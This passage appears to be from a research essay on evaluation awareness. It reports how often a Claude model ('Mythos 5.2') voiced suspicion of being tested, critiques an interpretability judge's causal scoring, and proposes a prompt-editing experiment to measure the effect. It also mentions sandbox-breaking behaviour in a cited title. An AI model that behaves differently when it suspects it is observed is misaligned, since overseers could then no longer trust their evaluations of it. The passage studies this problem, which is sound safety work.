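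By November, signs of test awareness had become more common. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic acknowledged that this makes its behavior in real use harder to predict. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed transcripts from the company's audit, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10 for test awareness. A score of 6 or more meant the tools' readings linked that awareness to a particular choice the model made. As cheema notes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), 43 percent of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored at least 6, compared with 35 percent for Mythos 5.1.

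That score requires a causal judgment, and CHIVE's results are a reason to be cautious about it. On Gemma, the NLA's output almost never contained causal claims, and predictors who inferred causes from it did no better than those who read the transcript. The tools and models differ, so Anthropic's investigator may not have this weakness. But cheema objects that the Mythos 5.2 system card gives little or no estimate of how much awareness changes the model's behavior, or in which direction.

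Researchers could measure this by testing whether the readings improve forecasts of the model's behavior. They would take prompts from the audit and remove the signs that suggest a test. Before running the edited prompts, one predictor would forecast which of the model's choices will change from the transcript alone, another from the transcript and the NLA's readings, and a third from the transcript and the model's answer when asked whether it was being tested. If the readings improved the forecasts, they would have passed a behavioral test close to their actual use. The edits would have to be small, because rewriting a prompt to seem realistic may change the model's behavior for reasons unrelated to suspicion.
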